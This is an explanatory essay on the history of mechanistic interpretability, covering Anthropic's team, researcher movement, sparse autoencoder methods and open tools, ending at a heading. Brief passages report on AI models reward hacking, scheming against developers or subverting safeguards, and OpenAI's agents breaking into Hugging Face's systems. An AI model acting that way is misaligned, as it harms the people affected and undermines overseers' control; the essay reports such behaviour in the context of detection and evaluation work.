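# How Anthropic's Interpretability Team and the Wider Mechanistic Interpretability Field Have Shaped Each Other

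## Which groups study the insides of language models, and how have people and money moved between them?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT consists largely of billions of numbers set by an automatic training process, so reading the code that runs the model reveals very little about why it gave one answer and not another. Researchers in this field look for structure in those numbers. Anthropic has one of the largest teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have teams, and several nonprofits, university groups and startups work on the same problems. These groups often use each other's methods and hire each other's former staff.

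### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers, each made of many small units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the previous layer's output. "Activation" can also mean the whole list of numbers in a layer. Some neurons stand for one thing, as early researchers hoped they all would, but many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no apparent connection. One neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition model, responded to both cars and cats.

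Training may produce polysemantic neurons because they let a network represent more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a network has only two neurons to represent cars, boats and cats. It can represent a car as (1, 0), with only the first neuron on, a boat as (0, 1), and a cat as (1, 1). The first neuron is polysemantic because it responds to both cars and cats, but the three patterns are still distinct. Each is a feature, a pattern of activations that stands for one concept. A car and a boat together would also give (1, 1), so the scheme only works if most concepts are absent most of the time. Superposition is the hypothesis that real networks do this on a very large scale, representing more features than they have neurons by overlapping them.

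A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It takes the activations x and rebuilds them as a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each with a strength fᵢ. In the version that Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

where x̂ is the rebuilt copy. The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance. In the toy case the autoencoder could rebuild a cat as a car plus a boat, for which the second sum is 1 + 1 = 2. Or it could keep a separate cat feature, whose direction (1, 1) has length √2, for about 1.41. The separate feature is cheaper, so training favours it.

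In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that his company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

### Where Anthropic's team came from

The team's work began with Chris Olah, who studied these questions first at Google and then at OpenAI. At OpenAI he and five co-authors, among them Nick Cammarata and Shan Carter, published *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* in 2020. They studied individual neurons in image models and the connections between them. Amodei describes a typical finding, in which a neuron that detects cars combines signals from wheel detectors firing below the body of the car with other visual signals. A group of connected features like this is called a circuit.

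Olah, Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, where they made interpretability central from the start and shifted its focus from images to language. According to Amodei, who heads the company, the team worked out basic mathematics and software for this in 2021 and soon found simple mechanisms, such as one that copies earlier text. Progress then stalled because most neurons in language models were a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Sparse autoencoders offered a way past this problem in 2023, and Amodei writes that the team discovered the use of that technique "in parallel with others". He admits that his years at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influence his account.

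The best estimate of the field's size comes from an April 2024 job advertisement in *Circuits Updates*, in which Olah, Carter and three colleagues wrote that there were "perhaps 50 full time positions" in mechanistic interpretability in the world. Anthropic's team had 17 people, about a third of the total, and had hired ten of them in 2023. Its three main groups worked on dictionary learning (the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders), attention and circuits. A small fourth group was starting work with the staff who train Claude, to see whether a different model design would be easier to interpret.

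The estimate of a third is uncertain, and it is no guide to Anthropic's share of the field today. It is a guess by the field's largest employer, and because it counts full-time positions, it probably misses much of the work done by students and unpaid researchers, which mattered a lot at the time. It is also more than two and a half years old. Anthropic now describes the team on its website as increasingly applying its methods to real models, and lists 35 interpretability articles, but gives no headcount. The other groups have certainly grown. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), a paper from the startup Goodfire on detecting from a model's activations when it is cheating on a task, lists eighteen authors, all from Goodfire, which is one more person than Anthropic's entire team had in April 2024.

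### The other groups

OpenAI kept an interpretability group after Olah left, and it became one of the main developers of sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's team, led by Neel Nanda, has put much of its effort into building tools and training autoencoders that outsiders can use. In 2025 Amodei said both companies had "some interpretability efforts" and urged them to spend more.

EleutherAI is a nonprofit that began in 2020 as a group of online volunteers. It trains models and releases them in full, including Pythia, a family of small models made for research. Open models matter because outsiders cannot study the activations of a closed model like Claude. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, an academic paper that Anthropic's team recommended to its readers in April 2024, used a Pythia model with six layers and 70 million parameters. Decode Research, a smaller nonprofit, runs Neuronpedia, a public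 website for browsing the features that various groups have found.

Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, in areas such as rogue agents and child safety, and builds open tools for this work. Goodfire is a company that sells Silico, a platform for examining the insides of language models and of models used in biology and robotics. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their developers, and METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of the most advanced models. Neither is mainly an interpretability group, but both are relevant here because of their work inside the big AI companies.

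### Who moved where

The field has so few jobs that the same names appear on several groups' papers, and readers can follow some people from one author list to the next.

Nanda co-wrote *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the 2021 paper in which Anthropic's team set out its basic mathematics for language models. He left Anthropic in 2022, worked independently for a time and then joined a competitor, Google DeepMind, bringing Anthropic's approach with him.

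More researchers have moved the other way, to Anthropic. Hoagy Cunningham was first author of one of the 2023 papers that introduced sparse autoencoders for language models, written outside the large companies. By April 2024, *Circuits Updates* listed him as a member of Anthropic's team, and he helped write its review of research by other groups. Wes Gurnee was a doctoral student at MIT when he wrote *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) with Nanda and others. In 2025 he was first author of an Anthropic paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Jeff Wu was the senior author of OpenAI's main 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders and has since moved to Anthropic. Samuel Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, also joined Anthropic, though on its alignment side rather than its interpretability team.

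Goodfire has hired from all of these places except Anthropic, at least among well-known researchers. Tom McGrath, one of its founders, led a DeepMind study of the chess knowledge in AlphaZero and is one of three senior authors on Goodfire's reward-hacking paper. Lee Sharkey came from Apollo Research, which he co-founded. Cammarata, Olah's former co-author, also works there. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a Newsroom America article, Cammarata had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail, but changed his mind after going back to Inception v1 and its neuron that responds to both cars and cats.

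So Anthropic has gained more prominent researchers from this exchange than it has lost. But the sample comes from author lists, so it is skewed toward people who publish and would miss an engineer who left Anthropic quietly for a startup. Among the newcomers, Cunningham and Wu had each worked on sparse autoencoders elsewhere before Anthropic employed them, which makes it hard to treat the team's later work with the method as developed entirely in-house.

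Two training programmes supply many of the new entrants. MATS, which began in late 2021, pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors from companies and nonprofits for projects lasting several months, and several hundred people have completed it. Nanda has been one of its most active interpretability mentors, so many young researchers learned the subject from a former member of Anthropic's team who works for Google. The Anthropic Fellows Program is closer to a trial period with one employer. Anthropic announced it in late 2024 with places for ten to fifteen people, who would receive a stipend and work with an Anthropic mentor on a six-month project. The company has since reported that over 80% of the first cohort produced papers and over 40% joined it full-time.

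Some people have taken part in both programs. As a MATS scholar under Nanda, Andy Arditi worked on a well-known 2024 paper about how models refuse requests. He then worked as a Fellow on Anthropic's 2025 paper on "persona vectors", patterns of activation that correspond to character traits. Fellows have also written software that outsiders use to repeat Anthropic's work. But Fellows can't normally inspect Claude's internals. Anthropic has told applicants to expect to work mainly with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and with the public interfaces that customers use.

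### Anthropic's stake in Goodfire, and OpenAI's offer

Anthropic has also invested in Goodfire, joining a $50 million round led by the venture firm Menlo Ventures in April 2025. In his essay, published the same month, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "investing in interpretability startups", and he thanked McGrath for comments on a draft. He also wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and that competitors who disliked this should put more money into it themselves.

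In the summer of 2026, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, an interpretability startup that Anthropic had helped to fund. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. The price under discussion was at least four times the $1.25 billion at which investors had valued Goodfire that February. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that the two sides discussed either an acquisition or a partnership and that Cammarata's work particularly interested Altman. Had the purchase gone through, OpenAI would have regained Cammarata, who had been in its original circuits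 group.

The deal did not go through, and the public explanation is thin and second-hand. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) relays the report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable some other way. He counts this in favour of the founders' motives. He may be right, although a company whose price has just quadrupled may also have commercial reasons to wait. Anthropic's shareholding plays no part in his account.

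### Who gets to look inside

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would bring in staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine its models and safeguards from within. In September, Anthropic had pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Altman then pledged the same for OpenAI. This followed the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

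Goodfire's part is the only one of the four that centres on interpretability. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire will embed interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz remarks that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", which is a fair description. The arrangement gives an outside interpretability group rare access to a leading company's unreleased models, but it is a weak form of public scrutiny.

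The other three act more as inspectors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and plans to test the company's monitoring separately. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults.

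Transluce has been the most open about the conditions of its access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December, with no payment to Transluce beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Its staff may read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one internal to OpenAI, but may not publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI approves the visiting staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access and hopes for a broader arrangement in early 2027.

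Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff beyond the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

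Anthropic gives a team from METR employee-like access, and the team will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic is in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, the only one it has named.

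None of the organisations Anthropic has named is an interpretability group. Although it is an investor in Goodfire, Anthropic has announced nothing for outsiders that resembles Goodfire's place at OpenAI. It may see less need for such an arrangement because its own team is large. As a result, researchers who want to check a finding about Claude on Claude itself have to work for Anthropic in practice, while others have to test the team's methods on open-weight models.

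## Who developed sparse autoencoders for language models, and what did each group take from the others?

Several groups developed sparse autoencoders for language models. Anthropic described the problem they address in 2022 and listed possible solutions. Later that year, three researchers at another company showed that one of the simplest solutions worked on artificial data. In the autumn of 2023, two teams published results on language models nineteen days apart. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then each changed the method, and Anthropic adopted Google DeepMind's version.

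### The first experiments

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Anthropic's team showed that small networks can learn to overlap their features when each feature is rarely present. The team suggested three ways to deal with this superposition: building models without it, using dictionary learning to separate an ordinary model's features after training, or combining the two. Olshausen and Field had introduced dictionary learning in the 1990s, and Yun and colleagues had tried a form of it on a language model in 2021.

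In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published the interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made artificial activations by adding together a few features at a time from a list they had written, then trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the activations without access to the list. They scored it by matching each true feature with the most similar direction in the autoencoder and averaging the similarities. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the autoencoder recovered almost all the true features, even when it had up to eight times as many directions as there were features. This slightly surprised them, because an autoencoder could in principle reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions.

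Their results on a real language model with six layers were much less clear. Autoencoders of different sizes often found quite different features, a bad sign because any two that had found the true features should agree. The three also estimated, very tentatively, that a model whose internal lists were 256 numbers long held over 100,000 features. If so, extracting a large model's features might take more compute than training it. In a retrospective on the report, Sharkey suspected that these autoencoders had been undertrained, and regretted giving a number that many readers took too seriously.

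The report's code was proprietary, so outsiders had to write their own. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a June 2023 post with open code, reproduced the results on artificial data. It also mentions that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had replicated them.

### Two papers in nineteen days

On 15 September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that the method worked on language models. The team, which included Sharkey, came from EleutherAI, MATS and Apollo Research. At Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October.

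The two teams studied different parts of different models. A transformer, the design behind most language models, processes text in short pieces called tokens. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP step, which contains the neurons and processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input. Cunningham's team mainly studied the residual streams of two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Anthropic's team studied the 512 neurons in the MLP step of a one-layer model.

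Anthropic trained on far more data than Cunningham's team, 8 billion activations against roughly 10 million tokens, and used larger dictionaries. These ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and Anthropic concentrated on one with 4,096. In their main interpretability test, Cunningham and colleagues used dictionaries with only twice as many features as the residual stream has dimensions.

That test used a scoring method from OpenAI. A language model reads texts on which a feature is active, writes a description of the feature, and then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Sparse autoencoder features scored higher on average than individual dimensions, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. But the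 advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly disappeared by the last one. The scores were also modest, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 for the first five features in one layer.

Cunningham's team also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. They gave the model unfinished texts. In one, Alice and Bob visit a shop and Alice then hands a snack to someone, so the model should complete the text with "Bob". They ran the model again with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and copied some of the feature values from that run into the first. Copying relatively few features made the model's predictions resemble those for the "Vanessa" version, while getting the same effect with principal components took more edits.

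Anthropic had first spent considerable time trying to build models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues explain that they gave up because training can favour polysemantic neurons even when there is no superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and has to predict the next token from four equally common features, A to D, each of which calls for a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among the other three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, which has the lower loss.

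With the autoencoder, by contrast, they found features for Arabic script and DNA sequences, among others. A human rater who didn't know which were features and which were neurons scored the features as much more interpretable. Turning up the Arabic feature made the model write Arabic. They also found pairs of features that work together across tokens. One fires on words in capitals and makes an underscore more likely, and another fires on underscores and makes capitals more likely, so together they can produce variable names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. In larger dictionaries, features tended to split into narrower ones, such as "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics. Nobody had expected hundreds of features for "the", and it was unclear how many reflected the model's own structure rather than the method used to find them.

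Anthropic's study was more thorough, but its model was so simple that the results might not have carried over to useful models. Cunningham's team had used more realistic models and compared the method with alternative methods, so the two papers were more convincing together than either alone.

### Who deserves the credit?

Both teams credited others generously. Bricken and colleagues wrote that Sharkey's group deserved credit for "focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach", which Anthropic had treated as one of several options. They described Cunningham's project as a parallel investigation that *Toy Models of Superposition* had motivated. Cunningham's team took the superposition hypothesis from Anthropic and the autoencoder from Sharkey. Three days after Anthropic's paper, one of Cunningham's co-authors posted a detailed comparison of the two papers.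 The co-author described both teams as following the lead of Sharkey's interim report, but did not know how directly Anthropic had drawn on it.

Conjecture's and Anthropic's work was directly connected through Bricken, who is listed first on *Towards Monosemanticity*. The three Conjecture researchers thanked him for comments on their report and cited his earlier work on sparse features, and he had replicated their result by June 2023. He was therefore familiar with the idea well before Anthropic published. This doesn't show that Anthropic copied the idea, because dictionary learning was already on its own list of strategies.

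One reviewer of the interim report mistakenly treated the outsiders' work as a reproduction of Anthropic's, and Sharkey replied that the dates and contents did not support this. He thinks the report probably saved Anthropic's line of research between 0.1 and 4 months. Amodei's phrase "in parallel with others" fairly describes the two 2023 papers, but the interim report came before both.

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on its paper before publication. One of them, Neel Nanda, trained his own autoencoders on an open one-layer model. He reported that the core results seemed to replicate, and released two trained autoencoders, a tutorial and rough training code.

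Nanda also found that more than half of his features almost never fired, and that nearly all of these detected the same direction in the activations, even after he retrained from a different random start. In February 2024 Anthropic suggested that these features had never become useful, and that training had pushed their weights towards zero except on a few neurons that are always slightly active, which gave them all the same direction. In Cunningham's design, each feature uses one direction both to detect a concept and to rebuild it. When Nanda let the two directions differ, their median similarity was only 0.5, where 1 means identical, so he argued against forcing them to match.

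### The equations

By April 2024 Anthropic had settled on the loss given earlier, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, averaged over the data. Two equations produce the strengths f and the copy x̂ that go into it:

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the weight table Wₑ measures how strongly x points towards one feature, and bₑ adds a constant for each feature to give its pre-activation. ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, which gives the feature strengths f(x). The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each strength by that feature's direction dᵢ, a column of W_d, then sums the results and adds a list of constants, b_d. Anthropic suggested 5 as a reasonable default for λ.

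The last factor in the loss, ‖dᵢ‖, is the length of a feature's direction. Without it, training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty and leave the copy unchanged. In 2023 Anthropic prevented this by fixing all the lengths at 1. It later let the lengths vary and counted them in the penalty, a change it considered its most important improvement since *Towards Monosemanticity*.

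Outsiders also benefited from Anthropic's less formal advice. In early 2024 a MATS project under Nanda and his colleague Arthur Conmy released autoencoders for every layer of GPT-2 Small, an old open model from OpenAI. According to *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, advice from Anthropic and others had made training much more efficient. One of the most useful tricks was "ghost gradients", a way to revive features that had stopped firing, though Anthropic no longer used it by April.

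### TopK and JumpReLU

The sparsity penalty is meant to limit how many features are active, but it increases with their strength, so it also makes the active ones too weak. This effect is called shrinkage. A reader of Sharkey's retrospective gave a simple example in which a single feature has to reproduce the number 2 and the loss is (2 − x)² + x. The loss is lowest at x = 1.5.

OpenAI solved this by removing the penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used the TopK activation function, which Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the copying error, and the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. For the same number of active features, TopK gave better copies than ReLU, and the advantage grew with the size of the autoencoder.

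A month later, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) presented Google DeepMind's alternative, JumpReLU. It gives each feature its own threshold, sets pre-activations below that threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The sparsity penalty counts the active features, regardless of how strongly they activate.

Suppose four features have pre-activations of 3.0, 0.4, 1.2 and −0.5:

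| Function | Strengths |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 0.4, 1.2, 0 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds at 1 | 3.0, 0, 1.2, 0 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 |

A threshold helps when a feature's pre-activation is slightly positive even though its concept is absent. Suppose the pre-activation is 3.0 when the concept is present and 0.4 when it is not. A ReLU autoencoder can remove the 0.4 by lowering the feature's bias by 0.4, but this also reduces the 3.0 to 2.6. JumpReLU's threshold removes the 0.4 and keeps the 3.0. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU also lets the number of active features vary from token to token.

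The thresholds are hard to train, however. Moving one slightly usually changes nothing for a given input, so the usual method, which follows the slope of the loss, has no slope to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the average loss over many inputs does have one:

slope = (E − λ) × p

Here p is how often the feature's pre-activation falls right at its threshold, E is the average increase in copying error from switching the feature off there, and λ is the penalty this avoids. Training should raise the threshold if λ exceeds E. They estimated the slope from inputs whose pre-activations fell within a narrow window around the threshold.

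JumpReLU copied the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B model at least as accurately as TopK, and often slightly more accurately, and its features were about as easy to interpret. JumpReLU's inventors ran this test themselves, but Anthropic ran its own in August 2024. It compared its standard autoencoder with several of the new variants, and had Claude predict when features would fire. The new variants all did about equally well, and better than the standard version.

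Anthropic chose JumpReLU for a new training recipe it published in January 2025, crediting Rajamanoharan and colleagues but changing parts of their method. It used the estimated slope to adjust all the autoencoder's parameters, rather than only the thresholds. It also added a small penalty for features that do not fire, to stop them from dying, and used a sparsity penalty that levels off as a feature fires more strongly. Anthropic had tried a penalty that levelled off with ReLU in early 2024, but shelved it because the features were so hard to interpret.

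Researchers outside Anthropic then took up the improved version. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a 2025 post from a MATS project, reports that Google DeepMind's original version needed around 2 billion tokens to train properly and never worked for the writer on artificial data, while Anthropic's recipe worked in both cases with much less trouble. The evidence is mostly personal experience and a few experiments, but the post came with code in SAELens, a widely used open library, so others could try the recipe. According to the post, people had mostly ignored Anthropic's recipe until then, and it had come without code or benchmarks. Most preferred BatchTopK, a relative of TopK that sets one threshold for the whole autoencoder.

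### Scaling up in 2024

Three companies applied sparse autoencoders to much larger models in 2024. In May, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported Anthropic's results on Claude 3 Sonnet, which customers were using at the time. OpenAI's TopK paper, which included GPT-4, followed in June. Google DeepMind released its autoencoders that summer, and *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) described how the company had made them.

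| | Model | Features | Reported cost | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million in three autoencoders | Not given | Web pages for browsing features |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, one late layer | 16 million | 40 billion tokens | Code, autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, and a viewer that includes GPT-4's features |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2: every layer of the 2B and 9B models, three of the 27B | Over 30 million in more than 400 autoencoders | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, and about 20 pebibytes of storage | All the autoencoders, a tutorial and an online demo |

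The feature counts are easy to misread. In Anthropic's largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 12 million live features, far fewer than the "over 30 million" Amodei later cited, though some of the dead ones may only have been very rare. OpenAI's autoencoder was half the size but had more live features, about 15 million, because only 7% were dead by the same definition. Gemma Scope's total covers hundreds of separate autoencoders, and Lieberum and colleagues warn that many features probably overlap.

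Anthropic's paper got the most attention for the concepts its features represented. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, even though the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others responded to deception, flattery and security flaws in code. The researchers warned against reading too much into these features, since a feature for lying may only mean that the model can represent the concept. They also thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features, and that finding them all with existing methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had.

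Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much their autoencoder missed by replacing GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's copy. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage from using the copy with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. I trust the first measure more, because setting the activations to zero does so much harm that even a poor copy looks good by comparison.

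Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used the autoencoder from Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* as their baseline and followed Anthropic's approach to dividing up a computing budget. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind took details of their training procedure for Gemma Scope from the same paper. Outsiders could do much more with Gemma Scope than with the autoencoders for Claude and GPT-4, because both the models and the autoencoders were open. Google DeepMind allowed anyone to reuse the autoencoders, even commercially, if they gave credit. With Claude and GPT-4, the public could look at examples of what made a feature fire but could not run the model to test a new idea.

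### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Google DeepMind's team has since published negative results on sparse autoencoders, but the company released a larger set, Gemma Scope 2, in 2025. It covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and combines sparse autoencoders with transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation. Other researchers already use it. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, uses it to study how further training on example answers changes a model internally. OpenAI's TopK variant is also still in use. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses it to study how models reason, and cites shrinkage as the reason for choosing it.

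Anthropic now uses sparse autoencoders largely to investigate bad behaviour. Its staff find a transcript in which Claude does something worrying, see which features were active, and can then use those features to monitor other transcripts. In June 2026 Anthropic described two problems with this method. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations to read, because an autoencoder gives a separate set of features for every token. Many of those activations also concern dull things like syntax.

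Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. They tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model. In one example, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features of an ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the new one was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that the new features described a turn more completely 77% of the time. But they were worse for telling turns apart. Claude picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with the new features and 95% with the old ones, which often record the exact words.

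## How did outside researchers get tools to repeat Anthropic's work?

Most of Anthropic's best-known results since 2024 concern Claude, whose weights are private, so outside researchers have to repeat the work on an open-weight model. They need software for reading the model's activations, a set of features trained on that model, and a way to search those features. Outsiders built most of these tools, though one of the most important builders had learned to do this work at Anthropic.

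### The open libraries

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic, because the existing open-source tools frustrated him. The library loads an open-weight model and names each internal activation. Researchers can record any activation while the model runs, or change one and see how the output changes. Nanda took much of the design from Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool for the same job. Anthropic publicly described Garcon in December 2021, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a relay of the team's news feed, but did not release the software. Bryce Meyer now maintains TransformerLens.

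EleutherAI released its Pythia models with their training data and many snapshots from training, so researchers can study how a mechanism develops. Its Sparsify library trains sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and its Delphi library uses a language model to describe the resulting features. SAELens, which Joseph Bloom started, also trains sparse autoencoders and loads ones that other groups have released. In April 2026 its developers added a benchmark of about 16,000 artificial features, which tests autoencoders against a known right answer. Conjecture's researchers had tested autoencoders this way in 2022.

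Johnny Lin launched Neuronpedia in 2023. Its page for each feature shows the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more or less likely. Lin made the site's code and four terabytes of data public in March 2025, according to the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*.

### Anthropic's reviews of outside research

Anthropic's team also read what outsiders did with such tools. In April 2024, five of its members published short reviews of four outside papers they thought readers of their own work might like. The reviews were friendly but included criticism and some unpublished results.

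The longest review covered *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which Samuel Marks and colleagues linked sparse autoencoder features into circuits in a small Pythia model and used the circuits to make a classifier rely less on irrelevant signals. Anthropic's reviewers thought this made "some inroads" on finding circuits at scale. They also saw a weakness in counting whatever the autoencoders miss as part of the circuit, since an autoencoder with no features would give a very sparse circuit made up entirely of what it missed. Marks's circuits also needed many features to work well, which suggested to the reviewers that sparse autoencoders might describe a model's activations compactly but not its computation.

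Wes Gurnee, who was not yet at Anthropic, had found that replacing GPT-2's activations with an autoencoder's copy disturbed the model's predictions more than random changes of the same size did, so the copying errors were systematic. Related experiments by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, published alongside the reviews, suggested that models respond to changes in feature strengths more than chance would predict.

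The other two papers did not use sparse autoencoders. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium to be less toxic and found that the training left its "toxic" neurons in place and only made them harder to activate. The reviewers saw a parallel with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to misbehave despite its training. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied how models keep track of which fact belongs to which person. The reviewers disclosed that Catherine Olsson at Anthropic had found neurons that fire on the first person named in a text, whatever the name, which fits Feng and Steinhardt's account.

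### From transcoders to attribution graphs

Outside researchers were already trying to describe models' computation. In 2024, Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski, working with Nanda through MATS, used transcoders to find circuits. Circuits are harder to find with sparse autoencoders because a feature in one layer affects a feature in a later one partly through the neurons of the MLP steps in between. Those neurons also respond to the rest of the input, so the size of the effect changes from one text to the next. A transcoder takes an MLP step's input and predicts its output using a few active features, so it can stand in for the neurons. The direct connection between two transcoder features then has a fixed strength, which a researcher can calculate from the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later one reads.

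Anthropic extended the idea across layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs built on cross-layer transcoders, or CLTs, and wrote that the core logic of their graphs was essentially Dunefsky's. In a CLT, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

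ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, E_ℓ is the encoder, a_ℓ is the list of feature strengths, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. Each D is a decoder from one layer to another. If a concept persists through ten layers, ordinary transcoders may need a feature for it in each layer, while a CLT can use one. But a CLT is larger, since a 12-layer model needs 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 decoders with a CLT and only 12 with ordinary transcoders.

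Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku and up to 10 million on a small 18-layer model. When they replaced all of the small model's MLP steps with its largest CLT, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it. Because the replacement disagreed with the model so often, they added back the CLT's errors as fixed corrections for each prompt. These corrections guarantee that the output matches exactly, but the CLT may still compute it differently from the model.

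### Tracing Dallas to Austin

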